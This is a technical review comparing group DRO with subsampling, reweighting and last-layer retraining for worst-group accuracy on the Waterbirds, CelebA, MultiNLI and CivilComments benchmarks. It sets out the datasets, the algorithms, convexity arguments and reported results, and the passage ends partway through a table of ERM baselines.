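# Data balancing and last-layer retraining compared with group DRO

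## Worst-group accuracy and the four standard benchmarks

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims to train classifiers that work well on every part of their data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, while group DRO minimises the loss on whichever predefined group has the largest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the method to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and group DRO became the standard baseline for later methods.

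Since 2020, several research teams have found that much simpler procedures match or nearly match group DRO. Some discard data from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Others balance only the classes, or retrain only the final layer of an ordinarily trained network on balanced data. None works in every case, and their failures help show where the gains come from. Most of the experiments use the same four datasets and the same measure, worst-group accuracy.

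### Waterbirds

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, so it can fail on new data. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to contain one. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and natural lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests) from the Places dataset. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds appear on land backgrounds.

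In this task, the background is the spurious attribute, and the bird's shape is a core feature, meaning a property that determines the label. A group consists of all examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which are rare because label and background are correlated.

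*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) attach these counts to the wrong groups. Both give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water. In the original paper, Sagawa and colleagues name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 images. Both later papers used the standard dataset, so the error probably doesn't affect their accuracies. But it makes waterbirds look like the larger class, when landbirds outnumber them by 3,682 to 1,113, and this matters for any method that balances classes.

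Consider a rule that looks only at the background and answers "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On landbirds over water and on waterbirds over land it is always wrong. Its average accuracy is excellent and its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups, is 0%. For a classifier $f$ and test groups $g$ of size $n_g$,

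$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Ordinary training gives a network little reason to avoid such a rule. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): it picks the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1% of that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network this way until it classified every training image correctly, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had fitted the minority images too. Its failure showed only on new images from the same groups.

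In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, so the background rule gets only 600 of 1,199 right, about 50%. To report an average that reflects the training mix, researchers therefore weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data, which brings the background rule back to 95%. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that the dataset also contains some wrong labels, but researchers still use the uncorrected version.

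### The networks and the vocabulary of balancing

The usual model for Waterbirds is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers then fine-tune the network, or continue training it, on Waterbirds. Because the dataset is small, much of the accuracy comes from pretraining. Using ERM, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% with a pretrained network and 6.9% with one that had random initial weights.

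Such a network consists of a feature extractor $e$, which turns an input $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, and a last layer, which is a linear classifier applied to that vector. In ResNet-50 the vector has 2,048 entries, and the last layer computes one weighted sum of them per class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and fits a new last layer, usually on a held-out set, which is data not used to train the feature extractor. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is last-layer retraining on a group-balanced set.

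Two settings that limit how closely a network fits its training data appear in nearly every experiment. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights $\theta$ to the loss; the usual value for ResNet-50 is $\lambda = 0.0001$. Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete, often at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best validation score.

Subsampling discards examples once, before training, until the classes or groups are equal in size. On Waterbirds, class subsampling leaves 1,113 images per class, and group subsampling leaves 56 per group, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Resampling keeps all the data but draws the mini-batches, the small sets of examples used in each training step, so that classes or groups appear equally often. With group resampling, each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of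 a landbird on land. Loss weighting also keeps all the data but multiplies the loss of rarer examples by a larger constant, such as 3.31 for waterbirds, the ratio of the two class sizes. Resampling and loss weighting are both often called reweighting.

Class balancing needs only class labels, which every classification dataset has. Group balancing also needs each example's spurious attribute, which somebody has to annotate. The terms vary between papers. LaBonte and colleagues call subsampling "subsetting" and resampling "upsampling", while Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for resampling alone.

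### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute because 94% of the blond people in the data are women. The usual model is again ResNet-50.

The other two benchmarks are text datasets, for which researchers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. In MultiNLI, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which crowd workers tended to use when writing contradictions. Other negations don't count, so a sentence saying that someone "didn't move" belongs to the groups without negation. In CivilComments, the classifier labels comments from online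 forums as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, and LaBonte and colleagues give the same training and validation counts for all four datasets:

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Validation examples |
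|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 |
| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 |
| | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 |
| | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 |
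| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 |
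| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 |

Based on the group counts, the four benchmarks differ in how much the spurious attribute alone helps predict the label. On Waterbirds, a rule that reads only the background is 95.0% accurate, compared with 76.8% for always answering "landbird". On CelebA, gender alone doesn't help, because most women in the data are not blond either. The best rule that reads only gender therefore always answers "not blond" and is 85.1% accurate. The same is true of CivilComments, where always answering "non-toxic" is 88.7% accurate. In both datasets, much of the difficulty comes from a rare class, and the spurious attribute adds to it for part of that class. MultiNLI has three classes of equal size, but a negation word occurs in only 7% of the pairs, so the best rule that reads only negation is 38% accurate, barely above the 33% of a constant answer.

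CivilComments has two versions. The version in the table merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and has four groups. The other keeps the identities separate and has 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity. These groups overlap, because a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to two of them. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable, since the four-group version averages over all identities and can hide a low score on toxic comments about one religion. Izmailov and colleagues trained and tested on the four-group version. Kirichenko and colleagues describe an evaluation on the 16 groups, although LaBonte and colleagues list that paper among those that use the four-group version.

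Unlike Waterbirds, the other three datasets have roughly the same mix of groups in training, validation and test, so groups that are rare in training are also rare in evaluation. The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men, so misclassifying one more of them lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little without repeated runs.

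A method that does well on one of these benchmarks may not do well on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined eight benchmarks and 22 methods and found that results on Waterbirds and CelebA correlate only mildly. They argued that a valid benchmark should at least agree with other benchmarks of similar difficulty. To measure difficulty, they trained one model with ERM and another with a group-weighted loss, then took the ratio of the second model's probability for the true labels of the worst test group to the first model's. The logarithm of this ratio, $K$, was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. For the first three, agreement with other benchmarks fell as the difference in $K$ grew, as it should, but this was not true of MultiNLI.

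Each of these trends rests on a handful of other benchmarks, so the finding is rough. But it fits the counts, since negation words are too rare in MultiNLI to dominate the task. MultiNLI therefore provides weaker evidence than the other three datasets of how well a method handles a strong spurious correlation. Researchers nonetheless still use all four. For example, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses them with ResNet-50 and BERT.

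### Three uses of group labels

A fair comparison of methods has to account for the group information each one requires. Group DRO, group subsampling and group reweighting use the group label of every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 annotations before training can start.

Other methods train without group labels but use them in the validation set to choose the learning rate, the weight decay or the stopping epoch. Even ERM benefits from this. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their ERM model reached 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for standard settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks, fell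 by 10.4 to 24.4 points depending on the method, and by 15.6 points for ERM.

Part of that loss may be avoidable. LaBonte and colleagues chose among several ways of balancing classes on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. On all three, selecting by the lowest per-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy. But they did not use the lowest per-class accuracy to tune learning rates or weight decay.

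DFR goes further and fits parameters to the group-labelled validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues first used half of that set to fit the last layer and the other half to choose the strength of a penalty on its weights, then refitted the layer on group-balanced samples from the whole set. DFR needs no group labels for the training data, which on CelebA reduces the number of images to annotate from 182,637 (training and validation together) to 19,867. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model, not only to tune it.

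That advice is sensible for practitioners, but it complicates the comparison with group DRO, which does not train on the validation images. On Waterbirds the difference is large, because the evenly spread validation set contains 599 minority-group images and the training set only 240. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that refits the last layer on a group-balanced part of the training set and uses the validation labels only for tuning, as group DRO does.

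## Group DRO and its first comparison with reweighting

Group DRO replaces the average loss of ERM with a maximum over the groups. Sagawa and colleagues look for the parameters that solve

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the mean training loss of group $g$. The size of a group has no influence on this objective. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest mean loss, they determine the objective alone, and the 3,498 landbirds on land don't count at all. The finished classifier reads only the input and needs no group label.

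Group DRO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, an older field concerned with minimising the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore prepares a classifier for any change in the proportions of the groups, but not for changes within a group.

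### The online algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass over the whole training set before every step. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by giving each of the $m$ groups a weight $q_g$. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the algorithm adjusts them during training to solve the equivalent problem

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The weights start out equal. As Sagawa and colleagues set it out, each step then does the following:

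1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$, where $\eta$ is a small constant.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ for this example, with the gradient multiplied by $q_g$.

In practice, each step uses a mini-batch, so it can update several group weights. Suppose two groups have equal weights, their mean losses in the mini-batch are 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues later used. The weights become $0.5 \times e^{0.02} = 0.510$ and $0.5 \times e^{0.12} = 0.564$. Dividing by their sum, 1.074, gives new weights of 0.475 and 0.525.

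Each update changes the weights only slightly, but the changes accumulate. If the two losses never changed, the second group would hold 73% of the weight after ten steps and over 99% after fifty. In real training, the extra weight normally lowers that group's loss, which slows or reverses the shift. An earlier algorithm for the same problem picked the group with the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they proved that the expected error of their own algorithm shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Their algorithm takes less than 5% more time per epoch than ordinary training.

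Because the first step draws groups uniformly, replacing ERM with group DRO introduces both group-balanced sampling and adaptive weights. The sample command for CelebA in the *group DRO* code repository also turns on both. If $\eta$ is zero, the weights never change, and the algorithm is group resampling with a smaller learning rate. Only a comparison with group resampling can therefore isolate the effect of the adaptive weights.

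### Standard training, weight decay and early stopping

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, and a network that does so minimises both the ERM objective and the group DRO objective. Losses are never negative, so if the average training loss is zero, every group's loss is zero, including the largest. Neither objective measures the network's errors on new examples.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They trained networks with standard settings until they fitted the training data, then repeated the training with either much stronger weight decay or very early stopping. The standard runs lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI, while the early-stopped runs lasted one epoch on the two image datasets and three on MultiNLI. Strong weight decay meant raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA.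 On MultiNLI, they tried seven values from 0.01 to 10, and none improved on having no weight decay at all. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
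| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement in this regime, but in their own experiments it gained 16.9 points on Waterbirds. That gain is compatible with the argument about zero loss, because many different networks fit the same training images, and the weights can affect which one training reaches before the losses vanish.

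When regularisation prevents a perfect fit, ERM loses accuracy on the small groups, where errors raise the average loss least. After one epoch on Waterbirds (only 38 mini-batches), the ERM network classified 93.8% of test images correctly on average but 6.7% in the worst group. Group DRO kept the loss on the small groups down, and this carried over to new images because regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Group DRO lowered average test accuracy by at most 2.8 points in the runs with early stopping.

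However, the regularised comparisons overstate group DRO's advantage. Strong weight decay and early stopping made ERM much worse on the image datasets, which explains part of the 79-point gap on Waterbirds after early stopping. Group DRO's best test results in the table are still much higher than ERM's, by 26 points on Waterbirds (86.0% against 60.0%), 47 on CelebA (88.3% against 41.1%) and 12 on MultiNLI (77.7% against 66.0%).

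Group DRO can help even when the groups are only approximately right. In a further CelebA experiment with strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the spurious correlation, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

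Later work confirmed group DRO's dependence on regularisation. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained group DRO on Waterbirds for increasingly long runs. Its worst-group validation accuracy became unstable beyond about 100 epochs, while its training accuracy stayed close to 100%. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (2024) addresses the same problem with a temperature-scaled loss, which allows weights to trade off accuracy between groups even in networks that fit all their training data.

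### The adjustment for group size

Regularisation narrows the gap between training and test performance, but not equally for all groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and strong weight decay, the gap in accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still leave the smallest group with the highest test loss. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

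$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The form $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, many of which depend on sample size in this way. Theory does not give a value for the constant $C$, so it was chosen from the whole numbers 0 to 5 by validation accuracy. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. The two adjusted losses are therefore equal when the unadjusted loss of the waterbirds is 0.23 lower than that of the landbirds. With $C = 4$ the correction was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

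With strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because it would add a constant to the average loss.

### Group DRO against group resampling

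As a baseline, Sagawa and colleagues included a simpler way of helping small groups, which gives every group the same influence throughout training. They call it upweighting and write it as a weighted loss, with weights inversely proportional to group frequency. However, they implemented it by resampling groups, which an earlier study had found more effective than similar methods, so they compared group DRO with resampling and not with loss weighting.

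They tuned all three methods on validation data, choosing the weight decay (on the image datasets) and the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy. The results, with standard deviations that reflect the limited number of test examples, were:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Group resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| | average | 97.0% (0.2) | 95.1% (0.3) | 93.5% (0.3) |
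| CelebA | worst group | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| | average | 94.9% (0.2) | 92.9% (0.2) | 92.9% (0.2) |
| MultiNLI | worst group | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |
| | average | 82.8% (0.1) | 81.2% (0.1) | 81.4% (0.1) |

On Waterbirds, group resampling alone raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points over ERM, and group DRO raised it by 27.7, so resampling achieved 88% of group DRO's gain without adaptive weights. The adaptive weights may not explain the rest. Without the adjustment for group size, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% with strong weight decay and 86.0% with early stopping, both below resampling's 88.0%. The tuning differed between these experiments, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that group DRO's lead on this dataset comes from the adjustment.

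On CelebA, resampling achieved a similar share of group DRO's gain, 35.5 points out of 41.1. Group DRO was ahead here even without the adjustment, at 86.7% and 88.3%. But the 5.6-point lead is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two errors are independent, and the standard deviations do not include variation between training runs. Group DRO also had more chances to find a good setting, with eight configurations on each image dataset compared with three for resampling, even though Sagawa and colleagues tried the adjustment at only one strength of weight decay to limit this advantage.

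MultiNLI is the clear exception. Resampling did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO gained 11.3 points without any adjustment for group size. Group resampling draws each entailment pair with a negation word about 44 times as often as each entailment pair without one. Sagawa and colleagues found that resampling overemphasised the rare group, to the detriment of the others. Groups with equal influence can still have unequal losses because some are easier to fit, and group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss is low. Idrissi and colleagues later also found group DRO ahead on MultiNLI, at 78.0% compared with 69.6% for group resampling and 67.6% for ERM.

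In the 2019 results, the first evidence on the question, resampling came close to group DRO on two of three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues emphasised the remaining difference and described resampling as a heuristic that may or may not produce a robust classifier.

### Fixed weights when the loss is convex

Equal weights failed on MultiNLI, but other constant weights might have worked. Some constant weights do work when the loss is convex in the parameters, which means that a line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The usual loss of a linear classifier is convex, including when the classifier is a last layer trained on a frozen feature extractor.

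Sagawa and colleagues prove the result with a standard argument. If the losses are continuous and convex and the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded, the order of minimum and maximum makes no difference:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{q} \min_{\theta} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the group DRO solution, which attains the left side, and let $q^*$ be the weights that attain the right side. Then

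$$\min_{\theta} \sum_g q^*_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q^*_g L_g(\theta^*) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta^*).$$

The first and last expressions are equal because they are the two sides of the previous equation, so the middle one must equal both. The first equality means that $\theta^*$ minimises the average of the group losses with constant weights $q^*$. The second means that only groups with the highest loss receive any weight. If the weighted average has a single minimum, ordinary training with these constants leads to exactly the group DRO solution, and the purpose of the adaptive weights is to find the constants.

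For a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two groups with losses $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(\theta - 1)^2$, group DRO minimizes the larger loss by choosing $\theta = 2/3$, where both losses are about 0.44. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second give the group DRO solution, but these weights depend on the shapes of the loss curves, so they can't be calculated from the group sizes.

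*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) describes an algorithm that makes the link to data balancing concrete. The algorithm trains on equal-sized training sets from all groups and measures each group's loss. In its simplest form, it then adds an extra copy of the examples from the group with the highest loss and trains again. In the example above, the first round ends at $\theta = 0.8$, where the first group has the higher loss. Adding one extra copy of that group's data gives the correct weights, 2/3 and 1/3.

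They also show the effect on a linear classifier, for two groups whose classes have different boundaries. Ordinary training correctly classified 97% of the majority group and 58% of the minority. The group DRO solution scored 83% and 82%. The minority gained 24 points, but the majority lost 14 because no single straight boundary suits both groups.

The equivalence also runs in the other direction. Słowik and Bottou prove that a minimum of any fixed weighted average also solves a group DRO problem with a constant subtracted from each group's loss:

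$$\min_{\theta} \max_g \{ L_g(\theta) - r_g \}.$$

In the example, equal weights give the solution to the problem in which $r_1 = 0.64$ and $r_2 = 0.16$. Choosing weights therefore means choosing how much worse one group may do than another. The adjustment for group size is another such choice, with $r_g = -C/\sqrt{n_g}$.

Plain group DRO sets all these constants to zero, which Słowik and Bottou consider wrong when some groups are harder than others. If one group consists of photographs from a bad camera, its loss will stay high whatever the classifier does, and training will sacrifice accuracy on all the other groups for small gains on that one. They recommend setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss that a model trained for group $g$ alone can reach. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025) instead argue in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a single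 classifier for all groups can be too restrictive when the groups differ substantially.

### What fails for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so only part of the equivalence holds. Słowik and Bottou prove that at any local minimum of the group DRO problem, some fixed weighted average of the group losses has a gradient of zero. Otherwise, some small change to the parameters would lower every group loss, including the largest. But the weighted average may have a maximum at that point instead of a minimum.

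Their counterexample has one parameter $w$ and two groups with losses

$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1 + w) + \epsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1 - w) + \epsilon w^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number. $C_1$ rises as $w$ moves up from zero, and $C_2$ rises as $w$ moves down, so the larger of the two is smallest at $w = 0$. Only equal weights make the gradient of the weighted average zero at that point. But both curves bend downwards there, so their average has a local maximum at $w = 0$, and gradient descent moves away from it. No fixed weights will train this model to the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example with two data points, in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

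The two teams disagree about what this means in practice. Sagawa and colleagues see it as a reason to use group DRO, since suitable constants may not exist for a neural network, and finding them where they do exist is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Słowik and Bottou reply that the usual algorithms for group DRO also descend a weighted average of the losses, so they cannot settle at a maximum of that average either and miss the same solutions that fixed weights miss. They also expect such cases to be rare in large networks, where studies of the loss surface have found very little downward curvature along the training path, though they acknowledge that this needs more evidence.

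The MultiNLI result doesn't show whether group DRO's advantage comes from better constant weights or from changing the weights during training, because Sagawa and colleagues tested only one set of constants. A direct test would be to run group DRO, record the average weight of each group, and train a new network with those weights held fixed. If the new network matched group DRO, better constants would explain the advantage, and if it fell short, the changes during training would matter. Weights can also differ within a group. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use a small set with group labels to learn a weight for each example, and repeatedly retrain the last layer on the reweighted data.

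Whether the constants are fixed or adaptive makes little difference if the network fits all its training data. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, point out that regularisation then determines which of the many perfectly fitting networks training produces. They argue that suitable regularisation makes group DRO and rebalancing meaningful again, and practically equivalent. Part of their evidence was a then-unpublished report by Idrissi's co-author David Lopez-Paz, who found that simple rebalancing could improve the worst group as much as regularised group DRO.

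## Subsampling and reweighting against group DRO on four benchmarks

In a study released in 2021 and published in 2022, Idrissi, Lopez-Paz and their colleagues compared four simple balancing methods with ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT) on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. JTT trains a network briefly with ERM, then trains a second one on data in which the examples the first one misclassified appear several times. They concluded that group balancing does about as well as group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI.

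### Methods and design

The four balancing methods are group subsampling (SUBG), class subsampling (SUBY), group resampling (RWG) and class resampling (RWY). RWG draws each example with probability $1/(m\,n_g)$, where $m$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the size of the example's group. RWY uses $1/(K n_y)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_y$ is the size of the example's class.

The study doesn't include loss weighting, so its results may not apply to that method. In 2025, Hill and colleagues found that the choice between subsampling, resampling and loss weighting greatly changes worst-group accuracy in Swin-Tiny, a newer image network, but leaves average accuracy nearly the same.

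For each of seven methods on each of four datasets, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings and trained five networks with each combination, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001, the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, and the batch size from 2 to 128 (32 for text). Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. They chose both the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The five runs with each combination differed in the order of the data, the initial weights of the last layer and, for subsampling, the examples discarded.

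### Results

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the five runs in parentheses. The first average excludes MultiNLI.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average of these three | MultiNLI | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 (1.0) | 79.7 (3.7) | 61.3 (2.0) | 75.5 | 67.6 (1.2) | 73.5 |
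| JTT | no | 85.6 (0.2) | 75.6 (7.7) | 67.8 (1.6) | 76.3 | 67.5 (1.9) | 74.1 |
| RWY | no | 86.1 (0.7) | 82.9 (2.2) | 67.5 (0.6) | 78.8 | 68.0 (1.9) | 76.2 |
| SUBY | no | 82.4 (1.7) | 79.9 (3.3) | 51.2 (3.0) | 71.2 | 64.9 (1.4) | 69.6 |
| RWG | yes | 87.6 (1.6) | 84.3 (1.8) | 72.0 (1.9) | 81.3 | 69.6 (1.0) | 78.4 |
| SUBG | yes | 89.1 (1.1) | 85.6 (2.3) | 71.8 (1.4) | 82.2 | 68.9 (0.8) | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 (3.4) | 86.9 (1.1) | 69.9 (1.2) | 81.3 | 78.0 (0.7) | 80.5 |

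Group DRO has the highest average across the four datasets, but its whole lead comes from MultiNLI, where it beats SUBG by 9.1 points and RWG by 8.4. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 0.9 points higher than group DRO, and RWG is level with group DRO. The differences on these individual datasets are small and don't consistently favor one method. Group DRO is 1.3 points ahead of SUBG on CelebA, 2.0 behind on Waterbirds and 1.9 behind on CivilComments.

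Idrissi and colleagues compared the three methods that train with group labels, using a test for equal means that allows for unequal variances. The methods differed at the 5% level only on MultiNLI. With five runs per method, and a standard deviation of 3.4 points for group DRO on Waterbirds, such a test would often miss a real difference of two or three points, so the result shows that the methods are close but not that they are equal.

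Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage on the image datasets. Idrissi and colleagues don't list the adjustment for group size among the settings they tuned, though it raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.9 points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. With the adjustment among their options, Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with Idrissi and colleagues' 87.1% and 86.9%. With these higher scores, group DRO's average without MultiNLI would be 83.4%, 1.2 points above SUBG's. Most of group DRO's advantage over balancing would still come from MultiNLI.

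The close scores are consistent with the link Słowik and Bottou established between group DRO and ordinary training on suitably weighted data, though equal weights don't seem suitable for MultiNLI.

### Tuning and the ERM baseline

All these scores depend on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, SUBG lost 10.4 points on average, group DRO 14.9 and RWG 17.2, which left SUBG with the highest average of the three. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing when to stop training on six datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points relative to the best possible choice. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points and needed no group labels. Tuning with group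 labels also helps ERM. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues but 46.9% in those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who used no group labels to train or validate ERM.

The ERM results of four teams, all obtained with ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI, show how much the baseline varies:

| ERM results | Tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
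|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
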